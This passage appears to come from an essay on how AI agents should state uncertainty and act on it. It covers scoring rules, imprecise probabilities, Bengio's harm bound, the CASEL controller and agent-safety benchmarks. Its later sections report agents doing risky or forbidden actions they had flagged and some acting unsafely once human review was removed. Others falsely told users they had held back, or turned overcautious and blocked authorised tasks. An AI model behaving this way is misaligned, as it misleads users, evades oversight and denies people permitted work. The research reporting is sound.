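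| 99% on 20 minutes, 1% on 120 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9.81 |
| "20 minutes" | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| "30 minutes" | 10 | 90 | 18 |

An agent gets the best expected score by stating the distribution it believes, and the worst by stating only the average. But understating the chance of a jam by a factor of ten makes its expected CRPS only 9% worse. Under the logarithmic score, the same understatement would raise the expected penalty from 0.33 to 0.47, or about 45%.

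For rare disasters, that difference is an argument for the logarithmic score, which Askanazi and colleagues give as their example of a good rule for distributions. Gneiting and Raftery favour CRPS because a few extreme cases can dominate a logarithmic average. The logarithmic score also ignores distance, so an agent that expected 29 minutes of downtime gets no credit for being close when the actual figure is 30. The score's usual form for quantities needs a smooth probability density, which an agent can't supply for lost records if it puts 97% of the probability on exactly zero. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with rainfall, because many days are completely dry.

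An owner can make CRPS more sensitive to disasters by weighting the deadlines so that errors about "more than 60 minutes" count more than errors about "more than 20". The rule stays proper if the owner fixes the weights in advance. Developers can also use CRPS as a reward in training.

Some rules that sound just as reasonable would push an agent towards false certainty. For example, an owner might grade an agent by how much probability it placed within a minute of the actual downtime. Gneiting and Raftery tested a rule of this kind on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure two days ahead in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested, so the distributions should have been wider. CRPS was best when Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by 1.62, and the logarithmic score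 was best at 2.41. The rule that rewarded probability within one millibar of the outcome was best at 0.02, which means claiming almost no uncertainty.

### Harm beyond the end of the interval

A central interval leaves out the extremes, which may be all the owner cares about. The agent that gave a 2% chance of losing a few hundred records and a 1% chance of losing nearly all two million would report a central 90% interval of zero to zero records lost.

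For harm, the owner can instead ask for an upper quantile, chosen so that the owner is willing to ignore the remaining chance of a worse outcome. The agent's 99.5% quantile for lost records is nearly two million. A lower bound is unnecessary because the owner only needs to be warned about large losses.

The pinball loss gives the agent a reason to state this alarming number. If "a few hundred" means 300 and "nearly all" means two million, then at the 99.5% level an agent that states two million has an expected loss of about 9,900, and one that states zero has an expected loss of about 19,900. But on a typical night the migration loses nothing, so the agent that states two million has a pinball loss of 10,000 and the other has a loss of zero. An owner who judged them after a week would probably prefer the agent that states zero, even though its expected loss is about twice as high.

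An interval can also be off-centre. The general form of the Winkler score that Askanazi and colleagues describe applies a penalty of λ₁ for each minute the outcome falls below the interval and λ₂ for each minute it falls above. The agent's best interval then runs from the 1/λ₁ quantile to the 1 − 1/λ₂ quantile. With penalties of about 11 and 100, these are the 9% and 99% quantiles. That is still a 90% interval, but the chance of an outcome worse than its upper end is only 1%.

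Upper quantiles can jump when a small probability changes. If the chance of losing nearly everything were 0.4% instead of 1%, the 99.5% quantile would fall from nearly two million records to a few hundred, although that chance would be only 60% lower. When harm comes in a few distinct sizes like this, a separate probability for each is clearer. Quantiles work better for harm that varies smoothly, such as the overrun on a cloud-computing bill.

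The other weakness is that a quantile doesn't show how bad losses can get beyond it. A 99% quantile of $50,000 is compatible with a worst case of $51,000 or $5 million. Banks and insurers often use expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases. But according to Brehmer and Gneiting, no scoring rule can elicit expected shortfall alone, so if an owner asked only for that number, no rule would make the truth the agent's best answer. The owner can instead ask for a full distribution, which can be scored, and calculate expected shortfall from it.

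### The choice of scale

Interval scores and CRPS are in the units of the outcome. Changing from minutes to seconds multiplies every score by 60, which does not change the ranking of agents as long as the owner converts all the scores. But average scores can mislead when tasks differ greatly in size. An agent that expects a 30-minute migration to take an hour is wrong by a factor of two, and its error is 30 minutes. An agent that is 5% out on a 30-hour migration has an error of 90 minutes. The second error counts three times as much in an average over both tasks, even though the second forecast is proportionally far more accurate.

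Taking logarithms fixes this, because equal ratios then count equally. The honest answer stays the same, since the 95% quantile of the logarithm of downtime is the logarithm of the 95% quantile, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts can change. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 10 to 50 minutes has a width of ln 5, or 1.61, and the interval from 5 to 80 has a width of ln 16, or 2.77. If downtime is 60 minutes, the narrow interval misses by ln 1.2, or 0.18, which becomes a penalty of 3.65 after multiplying by 20. The narrow interval is therefore better whenever the chance of 60 minutes is below about 32%, compared with 17.5% on the ordinary scale.

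Whether to score an interval in minutes or in logarithms of minutes depends on the purpose. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the ordinary interval score is essentially the only proper score for central intervals that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the forecast and outcome shift by the same amount. A principal who wants a minute to count the same in short and long jobs, such as an owner who loses $100 for each minute offline, therefore has to use that score, in minutes. Logarithms are better for comparing an agent's skill across jobs of very different sizes.

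In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked language models for intervals on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers ranged over many powers of ten, so they scored the intervals on the exponents. Otherwise, the few questions with the largest answers would have determined every average.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and zero is the most likely number of lost records, so the owner would have to add one to every count first. Logarithms also understate the differences between huge losses. Losing $2 million instead of $1 million adds the same amount to a logarithmic score as losing $20 instead of $10.

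An owner might divide an agent's average score by that of a simple reference forecast, such as one based on the shop's past downtimes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier score, at least, the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, so the ratio is safer for a long record than for a handful of migrations.

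### How many numbers to give

A full distribution can be a long table or a curve. Software can use either, but an owner making a decision may not want to read them and may need only a few quantiles.

Epidemic forecasters give intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the interval scores of several nested intervals and approximates CRPS. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the score with a median and eleven intervals, or 23 numbers per forecast. The score can be split into a penalty for width and a penalty for misses, so a reader can tell which one made a forecaster score badly.

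Three numbers could be enough for the shop owner. Suppose the agent reports that downtime is as likely to be below 25 minutes as above it, with a 10% chance of exceeding 45 minutes and a 1% chance of exceeding 150 minutes. These are the 50%, 90% and 99% quantiles, and the owner can grade them by adding their pinball losses.

| Stated quantile | Loss if downtime is 31 minutes | Loss if downtime is 180 minutes |
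|---|---|---|
| 50%: 25 minutes | 3.0 | 77.5 |
| 90%: 45 minutes | 1.4 | 121.5 |
| 99%: 150 minutes | 1.2 | 29.7 |
| Total | 5.6 | 228.7 |

The total is proper for any levels the owner chooses, and the owner can weight them differently. The owner should choose levels to suit the decision. An owner who has to announce a closing time needs the 95% quantile from the earlier example, while one deciding whether to keep a database specialist on call may care most about the 99% quantile.

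The agent can give a probability of success alongside these numbers. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) asks models forecasting share prices for both the probability that the price will rise, graded with the Brier score, and an 80% interval for the size of the change, graded with the interval score. The trial run had only 33 forecasts from a single trading day, too few to rank the models, but it shows that one short reply can contain both. An agent planning a migration would also have to say whether its downtime figures assume success. If they do, they leave out the nights when the agent abandons the migration and spends three hours restoring the old server.

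Even good quantiles for each quantity don't show whether the bad outcomes occur together. Suppose the agent gives a 5% chance of more than 45 minutes offline and a 3% chance of losing records. If records are lost only on nights with long outages, the chance of at least one of these problems is 5%. If the two never coincide, it is 8%, but no night is as bad as one with both problems. Gneiting and Raftery describe the energy score, an extension of CRPS that grades a joint forecast of several quantities. The owner could more simply put a price on each minute offline and each lost record, and ask the agent for quantiles of the total cost.

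## The view that the probability itself should be given as a range

An agent that puts the chance of success at 70% may have a record of 1,000 similar migrations, 700 of which succeeded, or it may be guessing. Philosophers say the two cases differ in the weight of the evidence, which a single probability doesn't show. Supporters of ranges think the forecast should show it, so the agent would say "70%" in the first case and "between 60% and 80%" in the second.

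The difference matters when the owner can find out more before deciding. Suppose the agent tries the migration on ten copies of the database and only four attempts succeed. Adding these to the long record gives 704 successes in 1,010 attempts, or 69.7%. If the guess is about as reliable as a record of seven successes in ten attempts, adding them gives 11 in 20, or 55%. The trials were worth running only in the second case, where they could easily have changed the owner's mind.

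*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Bayesian method for calculating a range, which combines a starting assumption with test results. Because the right starting assumption is unknown, the method uses intervals for the assumption's parameters, and these produce lower and upper bounds on a model's reliability. In a much simpler version, the agent adds two imaginary attempts to its record, counting both as failures for the lower bound and both as successes for the upper bound.

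| Record | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0% | 100% |
| 7 successes in 10 | 58% | 75% |
| 70 successes in 100 | 69% | 71% |
| 700 successes in 1,000 | 69.9% | 70.1% |

These bounds measure how much the estimate depends on the starting assumption. They are not limits on the true success rate. After 1,000 attempts the standard error is still about 1.4 points, seven times the width of the range.

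Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) open *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* by asking what a 20% to 30% chance of rain means. One answer comes from betting. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) treats the lower value as the highest price at which the forecaster would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper value as the lowest price at which the forecaster would sell one. An agent that says "between 60% and 80%" would buy at 60 cents or less, sell at 80 cents or more, and decline to trade in between.

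A defender of point probabilities can reply that the agent should describe its evidence in words or give a distribution over the possible success rates, but a distribution also requires numbers. In an earlier example, the agent estimated an 80% chance that the old database stored names in a standard format, which made the overall chance of success 87.6%. If it has never seen a database like this one, it may have no basis for the 80%. It can still defend a 97% chance of success with the standard format and a 50% chance with the unusual one, so it can give a range of 50% to 97%. With a 90% threshold, approval makes sense only if the standard format is at least 85% likely, so the owner should have someone check the format.

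The width of a range doesn't show whether further checking would narrow it. The range might be wide because the agent hasn't checked something it could, or because the outcome depends on something nobody can check in advance, such as whether a network provider will have an outage tonight. The agent should therefore say what the range depends on as well as how wide it is.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about debates over AI risk, makes a similar argument about unprecedented events. It suggests reporting "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", where the last part allows for flaws the forecaster can't identify in their own model. An agent that puts 75% on success, 10% on failure and 15% on having misunderstood the situation is giving a 75% to 90% chance of success. Some replies object that this is ordinary uncertainty, which a forecaster can quantify.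 One suggests naming the circumstances in which the model would fail. That is good advice for an agent, although it can only name the circumstances it has thought of.

### One flaw behind a thousand actions

Suppose an agent is about to issue 1,000 refunds. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10 will fail, and almost certainly between 3 and 20. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance the refund code has a flaw that makes one refund in ten fail, and that otherwise none fail. Each refund still has a 1% chance of failing, and the average number of failures is still 10. But usually there are no failures, and one time in ten there are about 100.

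An owner who can cope with 30 failures but not with 100 faces almost no risk in the first case and a 10% chance of disaster in the second. The owner should also supervise the two cases differently. If the agent issues the refunds one at a time and can see immediately whether each has worked, stopping at the first failure limits the damage from the flaw to one bad refund. If the first 50 refunds go through, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 0.06%, whereas with a known 1% failure rate, the next refund would still have a 1% chance of failing.

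This is a strong argument against relying on "a 1% chance of failure per refund", but a weaker one for ranges, because the agent can forecast the number of failures as a distribution, with 90% on zero and 10% on about 100. That forecast is more useful than "a failure rate between 0% and 10%", which doesn't show that the rate is probably zero and can't be 5%. The owner can also score the distribution with the rules described earlier.

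A supporter of ranges can still reply that the distribution depends on the 10% chance of a flaw, and that the agent may have no good reason to say 10% instead of 2% or 30%. An honest forecast might then be that the chance of about 100 failures is between 2% and 30%. Both sides can agree that shared causes matter, but they disagree about whether an agent always has a probability for the shared cause.

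### Credal sets and the decisions they leave open

The credal set behind a range contains every probability distribution that the forecaster considers compatible with the evidence. Singh and colleagues show that adding mixtures of these distributions to the set changes nothing important. If an agent has two estimates, 60% and 80%, every probability between them also belongs in the set.

With a credal set, one action is clearly better than another only if its average value is higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a successful migration between 85% and 95%, and the owner again stands to gain $10,000 or lose $90,000. Approving the migration loses $5,000 on average if the chance is 85% and gains $5,000 on average if it is 95%. Refusing is worth zero, so neither choice is better across the whole range.

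*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three rules for such cases. E-admissibility allows any action that is best at some probability in the set, and maximality rules out an action only if some other action is better at every probability in the set. Under either rule, this owner could approve or refuse. Gamma-maximin picks the action with the best worst-case average, so the owner would refuse.

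Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin applied these ideas to language models in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026). For each of three open models, they trained five adapters, small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. The five often gave different probabilities to the same answer, and the lowest and highest formed its range. The system committed to an answer only if the bottom of its range was above the top of every alternative's range. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses κ points, they recommend answering when the bottom of the range is at least κ / (1 + κ), which is the same as the owner's approval threshold.

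The rule made the models more cautious when their information was bad. On a set of conversational questions about short passages, the models committed to an answer 31% to 48% of the time, but only 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers swapped in the wrong passage. On unaltered questions, the advantage over an average of the same five adapters depended on the model and the questions. The researchers compared accuracy on the 80% of questions with the most confident answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, using the range instead of the average raised accuracy on the conversational questions by about 8 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on those questions was 85.0% with the range and 84.5% with the average, and the average was slightly ahead on another set of questions. All of these experiments tested answers to questions, not actions.

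### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

A principal who asks for ranges needs a way to grade them. Applying the Brier score to the more favourable end of the range, the upper value after a success and the lower value after a failure, would reward the agent for giving wider ranges. "Between 60% and 80%" would score 0.04 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) point out in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that "between 0% and 100%" would score a perfect zero every time. Grading the midpoint instead would give "between 60% and 80%" the same score as "70%", so the agent would have no reason to reveal its uncertainty.

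No cleverer formula can fix this. Let S(R; p) be the average penalty for reporting R when the true chance of success is p, with lower penalties being better. An agent that is sure of p should do strictly better by reporting p than by reporting a range R that contains it:

S(p; p) < S(R; p)

An agent whose evidence supports the whole range should do at least as well by reporting R as by reporting anything else, whichever probability in the range is correct. One of those probabilities is p, so

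S(R; p) ≤ S(p; p)

The two requirements contradict each other. For example, if a rule treats "70%" as better than "60% to 80%" when the chance is 70%, it can't also treat "60% to 80%" as at least as good as "70%" at every chance from 60% to 80%.

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper single-number score exists for lower and upper probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalised the theorem and used it against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that a set of probabilities can represent a person's beliefs. Schoenfield published a related impossibility result in 2017. Singh and colleagues add that it doesn't help to require only that an honest forecast score no worse than others, rather than strictly better, because the only rules left give every forecast the same score.

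The second requirement is open to question because a range must do well at every probability it contains. An agent might instead compare reports by their worst-case average penalty, as in Γ-maximin. Schervish and colleagues show that, under the ordinary Brier score, such an agent would report a single probability rather than a range. It would say 50% if its range included 50%, and otherwise give the end of the range nearest to 50%. With a range from 60% to 80%, saying 60% has a worst-case average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for saying 70%.

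Each way around the theorem has a drawback. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a strictly proper score that is a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary, so a principal couldn't rank agents by a single average. Schervish and colleagues recover the range by asking which single forecasts the agent would consider acceptable under an ordinary proper score. Under E-admissibility, those are exactly the probabilities in its set. But the agent submits only one forecast for each action, so the score doesn't reward honesty about the others.

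### Singh's lottery over ways to combine a range

Singh and colleagues get around the theorem with the randomised score mentioned earlier, from which the agent learns something about how the principal will use its range.

1. The principal considers every way of combining the two ends of a range into one probability, (1 − w) × lower + w × upper, where the weight w is between 0 and 1.
2. The principal announces how it will choose w at random, for example with all values equally likely, but doesn't reveal w itself.
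3. The agent reports its range.
4. The principal draws w, calculates the combined probability and takes the best action for that probability.
5. After seeing the outcome, the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the resulting benefit, plus a fee if it likes.

The agent is supposed to apply the same w to its own beliefs. If it believes the chance is between 60% and 80% and w is 0.25, it evaluates its payment as if the chance were 65%. Its best report for that w is one that also combines to 65%. Since any w might come up, including values at or near 0 and 1, both ends of the reported range have to match the agent's beliefs.

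In a simulation, Singh and colleagues gave a forecaster a range from 40% to 60%. When the principal always used the midpoint, saying "50%" scored as well as the honest range. When the principal always assumed the worst case, several other ranges tied with the honest one. The honest range was the single best report only when the principal drew w at random.

But the advantage of honesty can be very small. Suppose the principal applies the Brier score to the combined probability and the agent's range is 60% to 80%.

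| Report | Average penalty as the agent calculates it | Average penalty if 70% of such migrations succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 0.2067 | 0.2133 |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.2100 | 0.2233 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.3000 | 0.3333 |

In the agent's own calculation, the honest range beats "70%" by only 0.0033. In the recorded penalties, "70%" does better, because the real success rate doesn't change with w and the random weight only adds noise to the forecast. This holds for any success rate. An agent trained to minimise its recorded penalties would therefore learn to state a single probability. The scheme rewards honest ranges only if the agent reasons about its penalty as the proof assumes.

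It would also demand a lot from the shop's owner. The proof requires a different best action for every probability, but "approve or refuse" allows only two actions. A 91% forecast and a 99% forecast both lead to approval, so they would earn the same payment. The owner would need a finely graded choice, such as how much to spend on backups. The owner would also have to act on the random draw. With a 90% threshold and a range from 85% to 95%, a coin toss would in effect decide whether to migrate two million customer records. Drawing w only to calculate a Brier score afterwards would avoid that gamble, but the agent's payment would no longer depend on the owner's gains and losses.

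### Acting on the highest probability of harm

Ranges have a simpler use that doesn't depend on scoring them. An owner can set a limit on the probability of serious harm and compare it with the upper end of the agent's range. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent puts the chance of losing nearly all the records between 0.1% and 1.5%. The midpoint, 0.8%, is within the limit, but the upper end exceeds it, so the agent doesn't go ahead.

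*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio and colleagues, develops a mathematical version of this rule. It considers several theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the chance of harm can understate a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this, because the true chance of harm can't be higher than that.

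In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method leaves out the least plausible ones. It ranks the theories from most to least probable on current evidence and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory. Here is an example with three theories about the old database.

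| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of losing records if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 80% | 0.1% |
| Unusual format | 15% | 2% |
| Hidden corruption | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of losing records is about 2.4%. With α at 0.1, the method drops the corruption theory and the bound is 2%, which is below the average and so not cautious. With α at 0.03, it keeps all three theories and the bound rises to 40%.

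Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step of a task with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If the true theory began at 5%, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the list, so it would not protect an agent from corruption the agent never considered.

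They tested the method in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and an unusually high payoff caused a fatal explosion. There were 1,024 theories with equal initial probabilities, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the safeguard rarely intervened and the agent often died. At values in between, the safeguard performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that used the average probability of harm. The method was therefore clearly more cautious only at settings where the agent could hardly do anything.

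### A wide enough range blocks everything

An agent that always says the chance of disaster is "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, but under an upper-value rule it never acts. Narrower ranges can also stop it from acting if the limit is strict. With the two imaginary attempts from earlier, the upper bound on the failure rate after n attempts without a failure is 2 / (n + 2). An owner with a limit of 0.1% would have to see about 2,000 successful migrations, with no failures, before allowing the next. A blocked agent can't build that record on real databases, so it would need to practise on copies, which may not have the same problems.

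More careful analysis can make this worse, because each theory or model an agent adds to its set can raise the upper value but never lower it. Manchingal and colleagues prove the equivalent for their system, showing that when the list of possible answers is fixed, adding an adapter never reduces the number of answers that can't be ruled out. But they also warn that five adapters on one underlying model can share its mistakes, so their range may be too narrow even when all five agree.

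Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since under some simple theories harmless actions may count as harmful however much data the agent collects. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are safe. An owner can also apply the same caution to doing nothing. If the chance of losing the records in the migration is at most 1.5%, but the chance of losing them this year because the ageing server fails could be as high as 10%, rejecting the migration based on its risk alone means choosing the option with the higher upper value.

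## The view that uncertainty should change the action, not only the report

This view holds that an uncertain agent should act on its uncertainty, for example by checking a fact, asking a question, rehearsing on a copy or stopping. Telling the shop owner that the migration has a 90% chance of success doesn't make it more likely to succeed. The estimate helps only if it changes what happens next, and the owner may be asleep and unable to respond when the agent is ready to switch servers.

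In the earlier example, a $500 rehearsal raised the average value of a migration with a 90% chance of success from nothing to $6,250.

Making the action reversible can help even more. Suppose a successful migration still gains $10,000, and the agent can spend $1,000 on a full backup that cuts the loss from a failed one from $90,000 to $10,000. At a 90% chance of success, migrating with the backup is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 − $1,000, or $7,000. It is better than either refusing or migrating without a backup whenever the chance of success is between 55% and about 99%. A forecast that is wrong by 20 points might therefore not change the owner's decision, which without a backup depends on whether the chance is slightly above or slightly below 90%.

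### How CASEL chooses an intervention

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure in *CASEL*. A controller between the agent and its tools chooses whether to run each proposed action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage), ask the user a clarifying question, request human approval or abandon the action.

The controller estimates p, the probability that the action is wrong, and c, how bad the consequences would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of c starts from a fixed severity for each tool and increases with the size of the action, such as the number of records or the amount of money involved. Multiplying p by c gives the expected harm.

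Separately, an action's reversibility limits which interventions the controller can use. The controller sorts actions into four classes: read-only, reversible, compensable (such as a charge that the shop could refund) and irreversible. It can use a sandbox for reversible changes and for tools that offer a dry run, but never for irreversible commitments. It can ask for human approval only for compensable and irreversible actions. If the request is ambiguous, the controller asks a question before considering anything else, and if its information is out of date, it reads the data again.

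Otherwise it picks the available intervention with the lowest cost:

cost = γpc + λk + μq

Here γ is the share of failures that gets past the intervention, k is the computing it requires and q is the burden it puts on people. The weights λ and μ set the importance of computing and human burden relative to harm. In the simulation, verification lets 42% of failures through, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%.

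Suppose three actions in the migration each have a 20% chance of being wrong. With λ at 0.02 and μ at 0.015, the costs are as follows.

| Action | c | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the layout of the old database | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Change a setting on the new server | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
| Delete the old database | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

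The controller runs the first action, tries the second in a sandbox and asks a person about the third, whereas a rule based only on the 20% would treat all three alike.

### What the simulation found

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested the controller on simulated actions, without a real agent. Each of 20 runs contained 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each. Of the actions, 58% were read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. They counted a task as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. Every method except the first in this table used the same amount of computing.

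| How the method chose | Harmful tasks | Tasks with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| Highest p first | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Highest c first | 4.38% | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Highest p × c first | 5.82% | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's cost formula | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 46.56% | 0% |

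CASEL halved the rate of harmful tasks compared with ranking actions by uncertainty. Multiplying probability by consequence gave a slightly lower rate, 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to human approval. The advantage of CASEL's full formula over this simpler one is that it needs fewer approvals. Ranking by consequence alone led to the fewest harmful tasks, but it needed the most approvals, and its total harm was higher than CASEL's because it let more small failures through.

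When the researchers removed the sandbox and human approval, the rate of harmful tasks rose to 15.53%, which suggests that matching the intervention to the action's reversibility matters a great deal. However, they assumed how effective each intervention was rather than measuring it. An approver would have to be very attentive to catch 96% of failures, and people who approve many requests often are not. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every intervention, CASEL's rate tripled to 21.0%, though ranking by uncertainty was still worse at 24.3%. The simulation is better evidence about which rule to use than about how much harm that rule would prevent in practice.

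Asking questions helped when an action lacked information about what the user wanted, which verification and sandboxes couldn't supply. In a separate test, 10% of actions lacked such information, and a question was again assumed to remove 95% of the resulting errors. With questions, 8.4% of CASEL's tasks were harmful, compared with 18.5% for a version that used the same amount of computing but never asked.

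Adding a fixed risk budget for each task raised the rate of harmful tasks from 7.02% to 11.82%, because once a task had used up its budget, the controller directed its effort to low-risk actions.

### Giving agents the option to quit

The simulation did not test abandoning an action. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) studied that option with 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model imitates the tools, so mistakes have no real consequences. The user's instructions are well-meant but leave out something important. In one task, the user wants to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

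Each model attempted the tasks with an ordinary prompt, one that included the option to quit, and one with explicit instructions on when it must quit. Another model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Mentioning the option raised safety by about 0.17 points on average. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.39 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03, but the effect varied widely between models.

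| Model | Quit rate with explicit instructions | Safety, ordinary prompt → explicit | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt → explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because of how it was scored. A justified decision to quit earned two points out of three for helpfulness, more than any model averaged with the ordinary prompt. The test also had no matching safe tasks where quitting would have been a mistake, so it could not show how often the same instructions would stop an agent from doing ordinary work.

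*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks that lacked something necessary and 24 in which the user had supplied everything and authorised the action. Telling GPT-4o to pause before risky steps raised the share of hazardous actions it blocked from 53% to 83%, but cut the number of authorised tasks it completed from 19 to one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the number of authorised tasks completed fell from seven to two. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models blocked more hazardous actions and also completed more authorised tasks.

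A checkpoint outside the agent worked better. Before each tool call, a program checked that the required fields were present and that it could confirm the state of the system, and a separate model judged whether the user had authorised the action. With this checkpoint, the seven systems blocked 88% to 91% of hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of authorised tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each pause to come with a statement of what is missing and a specific next step. If the agent doesn't know which Sarah should get a bonus, it asks. If it can't tell whether a transfer went through, it checks once and then hands over to a person. If nobody has approved a binding commitment, it states exactly what it is about to do and requests approval.

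### Knowing a risk and taking it anyway

An accurate warning is of little use if the agent then acts without waiting for an answer. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what models know about risks with what they do. The researchers collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions in ToolEmu and used each record for three tests. In the first, a model read a short summary and said whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record. In the third, it took over just before the risky step and chose what to do next.

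The nine models recognised the risk in over 98% of the summaries and in 60% to 88% of the full records, but they acted with complete safety in only 5% to 26% of cases. GPT-4o, for example, recognised the risk in 99.7% of the summaries and 81.1% of the full records, but acted with complete safety in 9.1% of cases. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was not clearly smaller in more capable models.

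These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every record contained a risky action, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The third test was also stricter, since only the top safety score counted as a pass. The models' knowledge was still useful. When Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action using a short summary, the share of GPT-4o's actions that were safe rose to 72%. Telling the agent to be careful had raised it to only 54%.

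Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other, so an agent that always acts, or never does, would get no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59% of those they should not have completed.

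The agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved getting information. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. Some agents noticed a problem too late to help, and seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user they hadn't.

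Newer models act more safely when they have a safe way to finish the job. In *AURA-Eval*, leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where a safe method existed and in 27% to 40% of cases where it did not. When human review was removed, so that nobody could intercept the action, agents acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases they had originally handled safely. But agents most often acted unsafely because they failed to notice the risk. Better risk estimates could therefore prevent many failures, even if some agents ignore the estimates they have.

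*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 60 scenarios in which an agent could carry out an action but a rule forbade it. Qwen3-32B gave the correct verdict, "block", but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. To look for an explanation, the researchers altered the models' internal activity. Changes that strongly pushed a model's verdict towards "block" had less than 4% as much effect on its choice of action as changes aimed directly at that choice. However, adding a "block" message to the prompt strongly affected the choice. A warning from a separate checker might therefore influence an agent more than its own unstated uncertainty, although the experiment measured preferences between actions and did not run them.

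Asking a model how cautious it is may not help much either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly failed to link models' descriptions of their own risk-taking to the risks they took. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking also often fail to match what they do.

### Why stopping still needs an estimate

People who want forecasts can reply that an agent can't decide when to stop without estimating the danger, and that if it underestimates the danger, it will skip checks it needs. CASEL's formula includes a failure probability, and when Zhang, Shen and colleagues halved it, the share of harmful tasks rose from 7.02% to 16.6%.

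If the agent doesn't report its estimate, the owner can't question it. Bonagiri and colleagues told models to quit if they "cannot rule out negative consequences" for any action they might take next. Taken literally, this instruction would forbid almost any migration, so each model had to decide how much risk was too much. The models' quit rates on the same tasks ranged from under 1% to 72%. An owner who sees only that the agent has stopped can't tell whether it estimated a 2% or a 40% chance of losing records, and so can't judge whether stopping was reasonable.

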